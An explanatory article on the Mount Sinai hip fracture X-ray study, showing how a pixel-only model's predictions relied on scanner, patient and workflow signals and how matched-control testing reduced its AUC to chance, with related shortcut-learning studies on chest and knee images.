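# Hip fracture X-ray models that relied on scanner, patient and workflow signals

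## Hip fractures, X-rays and the information recorded with them

A hip fracture detection model takes an X-ray of the hip and scores how likely it is that the bone is broken. An obvious use is in the emergency department, where a fracture is easy to overlook and treatment often starts before a radiologist has written a report. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested a model they had trained on X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They concluded that its predictions came mainly from signs of who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case. A second model, from Adelaide in Australia, passed the same test, but a later audit found other faults in it. Understanding either result requires some knowledge of the injury and of how a hospital comes to X-ray it.

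### The injury, and why some films miss it

A hip fracture is a break in the upper end of the thigh bone, the proximal femur. It can run through the neck, the narrow bridge of bone under the ball of the joint, or through the thicker trochanteric region below. Most happen when someone with bones weakened by osteoporosis falls. Most patients are old, and more are women than men. The UK has around 76,000 patients a year, according to the National Hip Fracture Database (2023). Between 17% and 25% of older patients die within a year, according to *Epidemiology of Hip Fractures Due to Falls*, and only 40% to 60% of survivors walk as well after a year as they did before.

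Doctors miss hip fractures on X-rays either because they overlook a visible sign or because the X-ray shows none. Badgeley and colleagues point out that most missed fractures of the spine and limbs are missed for the first reason, which is a perceptual error. A break shows up when the cortex, the hard outer shell of the bone, has a visible step or gap. A crack whose two sides have not moved apart may leave the outline looking whole, and radiologists call such a fracture occult.

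Published estimates of how common occult hip fractures are vary widely. Tieu, Kroen and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Identification and Evaluation*, give a range of 3% to 10% of negative films. Jorisal, Sulay and Octavius (2024), in *An Umbrella Review and Updated Meta-Analysis of Imaging Modalities*, pooled 45 studies and found 44.8%. The estimates probably differ because they count different patients. The 45 studies covered patients whose films looked normal but whose doctors still suspected a fracture strongly enough to order another scan. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, put the proportion in that sort of group lower, at around a third. Even at that rate, a doctor's continued suspicion after a normal film is by itself fairly good evidence of a fracture.

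NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to offer MRI when they suspect a hip fracture despite negative X-rays, and to consider CT if the patient cannot have MRI or would wait more than 24 hours for it. *Comparing the Diagnostic Performance of 3D T1-Volumetric Interpolated Breath-Hold Examination* explains that MRI is better because it shows swelling and bleeding in the marrow around a fresh crack, whereas CT, like X-ray, depends on a structural break in the bone. Jorisal and colleagues put the sensitivity of MRI for these fractures at 98% and that of CT at 94%, although most of the underlying studies carried some risk of bias.

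Missing a fracture matters because a crack that hasn't moved can still shift under the patient's weight. *The Necessity of CT Hip Scans* lists displacement, late surgery and non-union (bone that fails to knit) among the consequences of late diagnosis. One often-quoted comparison puts one-year mortality at up to 46.1% with delayed or absent treatment and 18% with surgery. But some of the untreated patients were presumably too ill for an operation and would have done badly anyway, so it is hard to say how many deaths a faster diagnosis would prevent.

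In *Effects of Capacity-Related Delay to Hip Fracture Surgery on Mortality*, King, Wakefield and colleagues (2026) compared patients who had waited more than 36 hours for surgery because no operating theatre was available with similar patients who had not. They excluded anyone whose surgery was delayed for medical reasons. In 955 matched pairs, 5.2% of the delayed patients died within 30 days, compared with 3.1% of the others. After a year, the figures were 27% and 21%. These patients had already been diagnosed, so the study did not directly measure the effect of missed fractures, but a fracture that goes unseen for two days delays surgery by at least that long.

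### From the fall to the report

For example, an 84-year-old woman trips on a rug late on a Sunday evening and cannot get up. At the emergency department, a triage nurse writes down her age, the fall and the pain, and moves her ahead of people who can walk. A doctor examines her, thinks her hip is probably broken, and orders a priority X-ray. The order records the department, date, time, urgency and a short reason for the request.

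Then she waits, for perhaps half an hour. A technician takes her to whichever machine serves the emergency department at that hour, works around the fact that she can't stand or turn her leg, and decides whether the picture covers one hip or both. The machine saves the picture as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which holds the pixels together with a header, a long list of labelled fields. The header records which machine made the image and how, along with hundreds of other details, most of which Badgeley and colleagues dismiss as technical minutiae, such as the height of the examination table. Finally, a radiologist reads the image and gives a first interpretation and later a final one, and the reporting system records the time of each.

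Everything in this trail apart from the picture itself is metadata. Badgeley and colleagues sorted theirs into two groups. Sex, age, body mass index, reported pain and recent fall are patient variables. The hospital process variables are facts about how the hospital organised the care and made the image:

| Step | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Triage and examination | age, sex, reported pain, recent fall |
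| Ordering the X-ray | department, order priority, date and day of the week |
| Waiting | time from order to scan |
| Taking the X-ray | scanner maker and model, technician, radiation dose, one hip or both |
| Reading it | radiologist, time from scan to first and final interpretation |

Badgeley and colleagues took the imaging details from the DICOM headers and the waiting times from the database of clinical notes. They identified pain and falls by searching the doctor's stated reason for the X-ray. When they predicted fractures from metadata, they excluded information that did not yet exist when the X-ray was taken, such as the time to a final report.

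By contrast, a man of 50 whose hip has ached since the spring comes to an outpatient clinic on a Wednesday with a routine order, and a different technician X-rays him on a different machine. His hip is very unlikely to be broken. The machine and the day of the week don't cause fractures, but someone who saw only the two patients' metadata could make a good guess at which one had the fracture.

### Why hospital routine tracks illness

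The guess works because staff act on suspicion before anybody has a diagnosis. They hurry the patients who look worst, and the record reflects that urgency. The best-known measurement of the effect comes from blood and urine tests, not X-rays. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For each test, they compared predictions based on the result, including any flag marking it as high or low, with predictions based on the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. Both predictions also used age, sex and race.

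For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. In 118 of those 174 (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did. For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having an order on file was associated with a different chance of survival, usually a lower one.

Their example is the white blood cell count, a routine test for which both high and low values can signal disease. Of patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with three-year survival of 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the timing of a test can indicate illness even when the result is normal. Part of the effect comes from inpatients, who have more of their tests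 in the early morning, but it remained when inpatients were separated from everyone else.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude to show how easily a careless analysis goes wrong, so the 68% should not be taken as a general rule about laboratory medicine. They also acknowledge that levels of some substances in the body vary over the day, which would give the hour of a test some biological meaning. More relevant here, they note that a survival model built on timing might work only at the two hospitals that supplied the data, because other hospitals have different routines.

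In hip fracture care, too, waiting times carry information about the patient as well as the hospital. In *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, Katsanevakis, Farag and Norrish (2026) examined which patients in Nottingham waited more than four hours in the emergency department for a bed on the specialist ward. Arriving out of hours raised the odds of a long wait by 27%, and each extra point on a scale of other illnesses raised them by 5%. Patients who did worse on a short memory test also waited longer, possibly because staff had to find a relative to supply their medical history.

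King and colleagues excluded patients whose surgery was delayed for medical reasons. Of these patients, 13% died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of those who waited for an operating theatre. An analyst who combined the two groups would blame the delay for deaths caused by the patients' other illnesses.

Every patient in those two studies had a broken hip, so the studies show that waiting times were associated with how sick patients were, but not whether they were associated with fracture. At Mount Sinai, most of the recorded facts were associated with fracture. Badgeley and colleagues describe a further difficulty with X-rays. An analyst can separate a laboratory result from the time of the order because they are stored in different columns, but the same pixels in an X-ray contain traces of both the bone and the hospital's routine.

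### What a model does with the pixels

The models discussed here are convolutional networks, which pass small numerical filters across the grid of pixels in an image. Each filter responds strongly wherever the image matches its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Further layers of filters combine those responses into larger patterns, and a final step turns them into a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the network on images labeled "fracture" or "no fracture", adjusting its internal numbers so that its scores fit the labels better. Nothing in this procedure restricts the network to patterns in bone, so it can learn to use any pattern that improves the fit.

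The fracture models from Mount Sinai and Adelaide received only pixels, although Badgeley and colleagues also built separate models that took metadata as extra inputs. When a pixel-only model is said to rely on metadata, it infers the metadata from the image or uses visual traces associated with it. For example, X-ray machines produce images that differ in contrast and sharpness, and a patient's build is visible on the film. Some X-rays also have identifying text in the image, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues excluded such images when they put together a test set.

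The evidence on both models uses a few recurring measures, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose a model scores nine films. Four show fractures and get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five show none and get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Someone has to choose a cut-off, called the operating point, above which a score counts as "fracture". With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags three of the four fractures, so its sensitivity is 75%. It correctly leaves four of the five films without fractures unflagged, so its specificity is 80%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 60%.

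AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen film with a fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen film without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.0. The nine films make 20 such pairs (4 × 5), and the fracture film scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score shrank to a tenth of its size, the AUC would still be 0.85, but a hospital that kept its cut-off at 0.5 would miss every fracture.

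A model can also achieve a respectable AUC without using any information about the bone. In a hypothetical hospital, one X-ray machine in the emergency department and another in a clinic each produce 1,000 hip films. The emergency films include 100 fractures and the clinic films 10. A model that recognises the machine, and gives all emergency films one score and all clinic films a lower one, ranks the fracture film higher in 48% of pairs of one fracture and one non-fracture film. In another 48%, both films come from the same machine and tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.72.

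In this example the machine is a confounder, a variable linked both to the look of the image and to the chance of a fracture. The machine's visual signature is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the developers' data but is not part of the disease and may not hold elsewhere. The model's AUC drops to 0.5 at a hospital that takes all its hip X-rays on one machine.

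## Predicting scanner, workflow and patient traits from the image

Badgeley and colleagues trained 20 separate models on the same hip X-rays to find out how much metadata could be predicted from the images. One model predicted fracture, and each of the other 19 predicted a patient or hospital process variable, such as the patient's age, the scanner or the urgency of the order.

### The films and their labels

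The team collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken in the Mount Sinai health system between 2008 and 2016 on 12 devices from four makers (Fujifilm, GE, Konica and Philips). About 7,900 came from emergency departments, 4,200 from inpatient wards and 3,400 from outpatient clinics, and the department was missing for another 8,000. After dropping a few X-rays, the team used 17,587 for training and 5,970 for testing. It kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same set so that a model could not score well by recognising patients it had already seen.

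Only 779 of the films, or 3%, had a fracture label. The labels came from software that classified the radiologists' reports. The team trained it on reports they had sorted by hand and tested it on another 100. A fracture anywhere in the image counted, even if it was not in the hip, and a report that mentioned no fracture counted as negative. Because the radiologist often had several films of the same patient, some films with a fracture label may not show the fracture. Labeling errors like these lower the score of any fracture model. The scanner name comes straight from the file header and is rarely wrong, so comparing scores across the 20 targets is not entirely fair.

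Patients with fractures were more likely than others to have a recent fall recorded but less likely to have pain recorded. Hip fractures are painful, so the lower rate of recorded pain probably reflects how doctors fill in the order. A doctor who has already written "fall" may not add "pain".

### From film to ten numbers

The team first shrank each film to fit a square of 299 by 299 pixels and padded the leftover space. A fine crack visible on the full-size film can disappear at this resolution. The team also adjusted the pixel values so that every image had the same average brightness and the same spread around that average.

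Next, they passed the image through Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They removed its final layer, which classifies the object, and used the previous layer's output. This was 2,048 small grids, each recording how strongly one visual pattern appeared in different parts of the image. They averaged each grid into one number per pattern, which discarded most of the information about where the pattern was.

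The team then used principal component analysis to reduce the 2,048 numbers to ten. Each of the ten is a weighted sum of the originals, with weights chosen to preserve as much of the variation between films as possible, and together they kept 68% of it. The team then fitted a logistic regression for each target, which multiplies the ten numbers by ten weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. The fracture model and the scanner model differed only in this last step.

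This design made scanners easy to detect and fractures hard. Principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most between films, regardless of what is being predicted. A different machine can change the look of a whole film, while a fracture may alter only a few pixels. Badgeley and colleagues accepted the loss of detail because they wanted to compare many models quickly, not build the best possible fracture detector. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of what a detector with sharper images and more training would pick up.

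### What the ten numbers predicted

All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its maker and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUC for fracture was 0.78, so order priority could be predicted from the image about as well as fracture. Badgeley and colleagues report that, at the best operating point, the fracture model flagged 153 of the 207 fracture films in the test set, along with 1,480 films without a fracture.

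Logistic regression needs a target with two values, so the team kept only films from the two most common scanner models. The AUC of 1.00 means that the features separated those two models without error, but it doesn't show that they could tell all 12 devices apart. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper about software for detecting shortcuts, wrongly describes the Mount Sinai result as "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy". The model predicted the scanner from the image, and the result doesn't directly concern fractures.

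The team also tried to predict the actual values of quantities such as age and waiting time. Their predictions were best for the year of the scan, explaining 39% of the variation (R² = 0.39). The year may have been predictable because the hospitals replaced machines or changed settings over the period.

Some targets cannot have left a physical mark on the film. For example, the features predicted how long a radiologist took to interpret an X-ray with better-than-chance accuracy, even though the interpretation happened after the image was made. The model must have picked up something else associated with a quick reading, such as the look of films from a busy emergency department. The same may be true of order priority. A high AUC shows that something visible in the image is correlated with the target, but it does not identify what that is.

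The team also used a technique called t-SNE, which does not try to predict the scanner, to draw a map on which films with similar features lie close together. The films clustered by scanner and, within each scanner, by whether the image showed the left hip, the right hip or both. The scanner model accounted for 59% of the variation in the first of the ten components and was the best predictor of eight of the ten among all the recorded variables. This analysis was not limited to two scanner models, so it is better evidence than the perfect AUC that the scanner dominated the image features.

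Badgeley and colleagues found that 15 of the 19 variables were associated with fracture, so most of these traits could have served as shortcuts. When they analysed the devices separately, the other four were each associated with fracture on at least one device, although with that many comparisons one or two of these associations could have arisen by chance.

### How a machine leaves its mark

X-ray images differ in contrast and sharpness partly because each manufacturer's software processes them differently. Detectors also differ in shape, which affects the image borders. Technicians place metal letters in the field of view to mark left and right, and these letters vary between hospitals.

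Badgeley and colleagues did not test which of these traces made the scanners identifiable. Their preprocessing rules out the simplest explanation, a difference in overall brightness or contrast, because it made both the same for every image. But padding the images to a square could have introduced a new clue. A long, narrow film needs more padding than a nearly square one, so images from machines that produce differently shaped films would have different borders.

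Some of the same authors had earlier studied chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). They trained a convolutional network to tell whether an image came from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center or a network of hospitals in Indiana. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 737 of 771 Indiana films.

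Zech and colleagues then made heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The corners stood out, especially where a technician had placed a metal marker. But the network could identify the hospital without the marker. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. This probably overstates how widely the clues are spread, because each region in the last layer of a deep network is also computed from pixels well outside its own square.

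Testing small patches of the image separately avoids that problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, published in June 2026, took this approach with photoacoustic imaging, which builds images from the sound that tissue emits when it absorbs pulses of light. The models reliably recognised the device in tests that included patches as small as 3 by 3 millimetres. A signal in patches that small is more likely to come from the texture of the image than from a label or a border. X-ray imaging relies on different physics, so X-ray machines may not leave equally widespread traces.

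At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish portable chest X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test films correctly. They found out why when they later inspected the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The Fujifilm images carried distinctive text and were archived with their shades inverted, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was also more common on the ward films (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the difference in appearance was useful for predicting disease.

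The hip X-rays came from the same health system and included films from both makers. If any had inverted shades, equalising brightness and contrast would not have corrected them.

Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues used 40,561 X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder from a Stanford dataset, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021). They trained networks to detect abnormalities and found that labels on the films drew the networks' attention. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that covering the labels significantly improved performance and shifted attention to the bones. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and the result changed.

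The problem also appeared in a more recent hip model. *Deep learning based screening model for hip diseases on plain radiographs* (2025) used films from 1,226 patients with hip disease and 500 without. The first version of the model was 96% accurate, but its heatmaps centred on the letter "R", for the right side, and the word "stand". A second version, trained on preprocessed films with the markers removed and tested on raw films, was 93% accurate. Its heatmaps centred on the shaft of the thigh bone instead of the hip joint, so removing the markers was not enough to direct the model to the joint.

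### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained convolutional networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray could not plausibly show. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that their study, published in December 2024, used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The team could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, as Badgeley and colleagues had done with hips.

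*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, suggests how this could happen. It showed that a network could tell with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and that patients differed considerably between centres. If people near one centre eat more refried beans, a model that recognises the centre can use that to help predict who eats them.

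When the researchers removed the influence of variables such as the site or the machine's maker, the models used other patterns, and Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the attempts to eliminate the biases only marginally successful. Some of these other patterns may have reflected real information about the patient. A knee X-ray shows bone size, which differs between men and women, and men tend to drink more beer. The models may therefore have predicted beer drinking partly from the patient's anatomy and not just from signs of the machine or hospital, although they certainly didn't detect an effect of beer on the knee.

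The chest and knee studies trained networks specifically to predict each trait. The Mount Sinai team took the output of a network trained only on everyday photographs and compressed it to ten numbers, and the scanner was still obvious from them.

### Whether a fracture model uses what is there

None of these prediction results shows that a model trained to find fractures relies on the scanner. The Dartmouth researchers make the same point about their own work, writing that a model's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential" (quoted in Health Imaging).

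A probe is a small model that tests what information a network's features contain. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a paper about brain MRI, points out that a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because a flexible probe can learn labels that the network does not represent in any useful way. This objection hardly applies to the Mount Sinai probes, which had only ten weights each. The finding in the paper's title is more relevant, because if a scan's origin can be detected even before a network is trained, detecting it reveals something about the images but little about what the network has learned to do with them.

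The Mount Sinai fracture model used the same ten numbers as the scanner model, so its inputs included whatever information identified the scanner. Its weights could still have largely cancelled out the differences between scanners.

A recent study of knee fractures shows how hard it is to tell from accuracy figures whether a model relies on the fracture or on other signals. In *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, Na and Ahn (2026) used a public collection of X-rays from 186 patients, 128 of whom had a fracture of the tibial plateau, the top surface of the shin bone. Their network distinguished patients with the fracture from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.833. A simple model that used other recorded facts and no pixels reached 0.814.

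Patients with a plateau fracture were much more likely to have a CT image alongside their X-rays (126 of 128) than the other patients were (24 of 58). The network may have used signs of how doctors had investigated the patient, or it may have used the fracture itself and happened to do about as well. Na and Ahn also caution that their test had too little statistical power to show that the two models were equally good.

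In another experiment, networks sorted the fractures into six types, a task where guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.167. They scored 0.257 on films with the shin bone erased, so the surroundings held some usable information. The bone held more, since they scored 0.367 when everything else was erased, compared with 0.297 on the whole film.

Testing whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut requires comparing results as the shortcut's strength changes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* distinguishes between a model encoding a trait and using it. It measures how strongly models encode a sensitive patient trait, then checks whether stronger encoding goes along with less fair predictions.

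Zech and colleagues changed the link between hospital and disease directly. In their original data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of NIH films had a pneumonia label, so sorting films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. They then built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall in every dataset, but its distribution between the two hospitals varied. They trained a model on each and tested it on new films from the same two hospitals and on films from Indiana:

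| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals that supplied the training data, the model did about equally well there and in Indiana. As the imbalance grew in either direction, it did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. In the most unequal datasets, a model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.76. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the improvement at the training hospitals, because the Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia. But the improvement is hard to explain unless the models were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

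Badgeley and colleagues applied the same logic to the test films instead of the training films. They matched films with and without fractures on metadata, so that the metadata no longer predicted fracture, and the fracture model's AUC fell to chance.

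## Testing the fracture model on matched patients

In the imaginary hospital with two X-ray machines, the emergency machine took 100 films with fractures and the clinic machine took 10. A model that detected only which machine took the film had an AUC of about 0.72. To match the films by machine, a tester could compare all 110 fracture films with 100 non-fracture films from the emergency machine and 10 from the clinic machine. Fractures would then make up half of each machine's films. The model would still score every emergency film higher than every clinic film, but its AUC would be exactly 0.5. A model that used only the bone's appearance, and worked equally well on both machines' films, would do as well as before.

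Badgeley and colleagues matched real patients on the scanner and many other variables. They mention obscuring the pixels that identify a device as an alternative, but that would have required knowing which pixels to obscure, while matching requires only the metadata.

### Choosing the controls

The test set contained 207 films with a fracture label and 5,763 without. The team built four smaller test sets from it, each with all 207 fracture films and roughly the same number of films without a fracture, called controls. For one set, the team drew the controls at random. For the other three, it looked for controls that resembled the fracture films in age and sex, in all five patient variables, or in the patient and hospital process variables together.

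Two patients rarely match on a long list of variables, so the team measured how alike they were with Gower's method, which gives each variable a difference between 0 and 1 and then averages the differences. For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if the two films match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, the difference is the gap between the two patients' values divided by the widest gap in the data.

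Suppose patients are matched only on sex, age, scanner and order priority, and ages span 100 years. An 84-year-old woman with a fracture and a priority order has two possible controls, both women X-rayed on the same scanner as her. The first is 79 and had a routine order, so her distance from the patient is (0 + 0.05 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.26. The second is 64 and had a priority order, so her distance is (0 + 0.20 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.05. The second woman is the closer match, even though she is 20 years younger than the patient.

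The team matched each fracture film in turn to the closest control film not already used. It did not retrain the model, so each film's score stayed the same. Any difference between the results on the four sets therefore comes from the choice of non-fracture films.

Many records had gaps, but the distance calculation needs a value for every variable. Badgeley and colleagues treated "missing" as a separate category for variables such as the department. They estimated missing body mass index values from the other variables and filled in the remaining missing numbers with the median.

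### What happened to the scores

With random controls, the model did about as well as on the full test set, where its AUC was 0.78. Matching on age and sex made almost no difference. Matching on all the patient variables lowered the AUC to 0.67, and adding the hospital process variables lowered it to 0.52, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The counts of flagged films below come from a 2018 preprint of the study. In it, Badgeley and colleagues give the AUC after matching on both patient and process variables as 0.53 in the table and 0.52 in the text.

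| How the team chose the controls | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Fracture films flagged | Control films flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

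Between the first row and the last, sensitivity barely moved, from 75% to 74%, while specificity fell from 77% to 37%. Sensitivity could hardly have moved, because the fracture films and their scores were the same every time. The team did choose a new operating point for each set, but it always lay between 0.029 and 0.033. (These cut-offs look low because the scores are estimated probabilities, and only 3% of the training films had a fracture label.)

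A flag from the model was much weaker evidence of a fracture once the controls were matched. In the set with random controls, 76% of the flagged films had a fracture label, against 50% of all films in the set. In the fully matched set, 54% did, again against 50%. Even that small advantage is probably inflated, because the team chose the cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the test films themselves. The best of many cut-offs will usually look slightly better than guessing even if the scores are random.

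The model flagged 26% of the films without a fracture in the full test set, but 63% of the fully matched controls. Radiologists had reported no fracture in these controls, but the patients had similar records to people with hip fractures. They were thinner than average and mostly old, often had a fall on record, and had been handled by the hospital in a similar way.

### Whether the matched controls were just harder

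Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the matched variables were "the main source of the model's fracture predictions". One objection is that matching cancels out the metadata but also replaces easy controls with difficult ones. A random control might be a man of 50 with healthy bones, whereas a matched control might be a frail woman of 80 with thin bones and worn joints, whose X-ray would be harder for anyone to read.

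Statisticians have studied this problem in research on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease such as a protein in the blood. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* explains that matching makes controls resemble cases on everything correlated with the matched factor, so a valid marker can look weaker than it is. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, measured the effect in simulations and in data on critically ill patients. Matched studies underestimated how well a biomarker performed alone, and the errors were worst when the biomarker was closely correlated with the matched factors. In some of their examples, matching made the worse of two biomarkers appear better.

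Something similar happens with prediction models. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested a breast cancer risk model on 4,377 Dutch women. Its C-index, a measure similar to AUC for outcomes that happen over time, was 0.65. On small samples with one control per case, the uncorrected C-index was 0.61, and the bias grew when they matched the controls on a variable linked to the model's predictions. Giving more weight to controls that were unlikely to be sampled brought the C-index back to 0.65.

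The full test set result, 0.78, shows how often the Mount Sinai model would rank patients correctly in the hospital that supplied its data, and the 0.52 is a poor guide to that. The matched test measures whether the model can tell a fracture from a non-fracture once the metadata are no help, so it removes easy controls on purpose. Leaving the controls unmatched can also introduce bias. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* discusses a factor linked to both an exposure and the outcome. Matching on that factor biases the estimated effect of the exposure towards zero, but using random controls produces a worse bias in the other direction.

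The matching itself may also have distorted the AUC of 0.52. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that when controls are matched, accuracy figures can be biased unless the analysis also adjusts for the matched factors. An ordinary AUC compares every fracture film with every control, including controls matched to other patients. Suppose an old patient with a fracture scores 0.08 and her matched control 0.06, while a younger patient with a fracture scores 0.03 and his control 0.02. The model ranks both matched pairs correctly, but the younger patient's fracture scores lower than the older control, so the AUC is only 0.75 (three comparisons out of four).

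With more pairs the effect can be much stronger. If 207 matched pairs had scores spread so widely that no two pairs overlapped, the model could rank every fracture film above its own control and still have an AUC of only 0.502. Real scores would not be arranged so neatly, but the example shows that an AUC near 0.5 does not prove that the model had no information about the fracture. Comparing each fracture film only with its own control would be a more sensitive test. The paper's main claim is less affected, because a fracture signal could be missed in this way only if it were small compared with the differences in score between kinds of patient.

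The order in which the AUC fell is also some evidence against the idea that the controls were simply harder to classify. Matching on age and sex raised the average age in the test set from 67 to 75, so the controls must have been much older than before, presumably with thinner bones and more worn joints. Yet the AUC fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. If older bones made the matched films difficult, most of the drop should have appeared at this step.

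The last step is more telling. On the patient variables, the set matched on patient variables alone and the fully matched set look almost the same:

| | Matched on patient variables | Matched on patient and hospital process variables |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 75 | 74 |
| Average body mass index | 24 | 24 |
| Recent fall on record | 42% | 40% |
| Pain on record | 28% | 25% |
| Number of scanners | 8 | 6 |
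| AUC | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The patients hardly changed, so the further drop in AUC must have come mostly from matching on the scanner, department, order priority and other workflow details. A different scanner probably wouldn't make an intact hip look more fractured.

Order priority is harder to interpret because it partly depends on what the doctor saw. A displaced hip fracture often leaves the leg short and turned outwards, and a doctor who notices this will order an urgent X-ray. The leg's position also shows on the X-ray, and a model that had learned to recognise it would be using a real sign of fracture. Matching on priority would then remove some of the model's advantage by selecting controls with similarly alarming hips. The published results don't rule this out, but a turned leg could explain the whole drop only if it was very closely tied to the matching variables.

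The experiment also does not show how much each variable contributed. Badgeley and colleagues report that matching patients on symptoms made fractures equally common on the two most-used scanners, even though they had not yet matched on scanner. They take this as a sign that staff send patients to different machines according to their symptoms. The fall from 0.76 to 0.67 therefore cannot be attributed to symptoms alone, because the scanner may account for some of it.

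### Whether the model could have seen a fracture at all

An AUC of 0.52 on matched films could mean that the model detected fractures but gave more weight to the metadata, or that it could not detect fractures and relied on metadata alone. The second explanation seems more likely, given how the team built the model.

The training set had only 572 films with a fracture label. Badgeley and colleagues suggest this shortage may be one reason the model relied on indirect clues. For comparison, they cite a study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, in which a classifier did badly with fewer than 50 positive examples and stopped improving at around 200. Although 572 is well above 200, a fracture model probably needs more examples than a heart model, because a hip fracture may be a thin line, while an enlarged heart takes up a good part of a chest film.

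The model also had little detail to learn from, because the X-rays had been shrunk and compressed to ten numbers that mostly reflected the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues list both steps as limitations, and add that they used a simple training method and did not tune its settings.

They also list the labeling errors as a limitation, but fracture labels on films that don't show the fracture can't explain an AUC as low as 0.52. If a fifth of the fracture films showed no visible fracture, a detector that scored every visible fracture above every control and did no better than chance on the rest would still have an AUC of 0.9. For its AUC to drop to 0.52, 96% of the fracture films would have to show no visible fracture.

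Errors among the controls are harder to assess. The team had only the radiologists' reports to go on, with no MRI scans to confirm them. Matching selects controls whom doctors had good reason to suspect of having a fracture, so occult and missed fractures are probably more common among them than among random controls. When the model flags a fracture that the radiologist missed, the test counts the flag as a mistake. Such cases would have to be very numerous to matter much, though, because the model flagged 128 of the 204 controls.

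Matching the training films as well as the test films would be one way to find out whether the films contained a usable fracture signal, because a new model could then gain nothing from the metadata. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes this approach for brain scans and notes its drawbacks, which are that matching discards much of the data and narrows the range of people the model learns from. At Mount Sinai, matching one control to each of the 572 fracture films would leave about 1,150 of the 17,587 films, so few that a new model's failure would be weak evidence that the signal was missing.

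These points affect what the result means more than whether it is true. The model's fracture predictions did come mainly from the metadata or from things closely tied to them, but this does not show that the model had a better signal available and did not use it.

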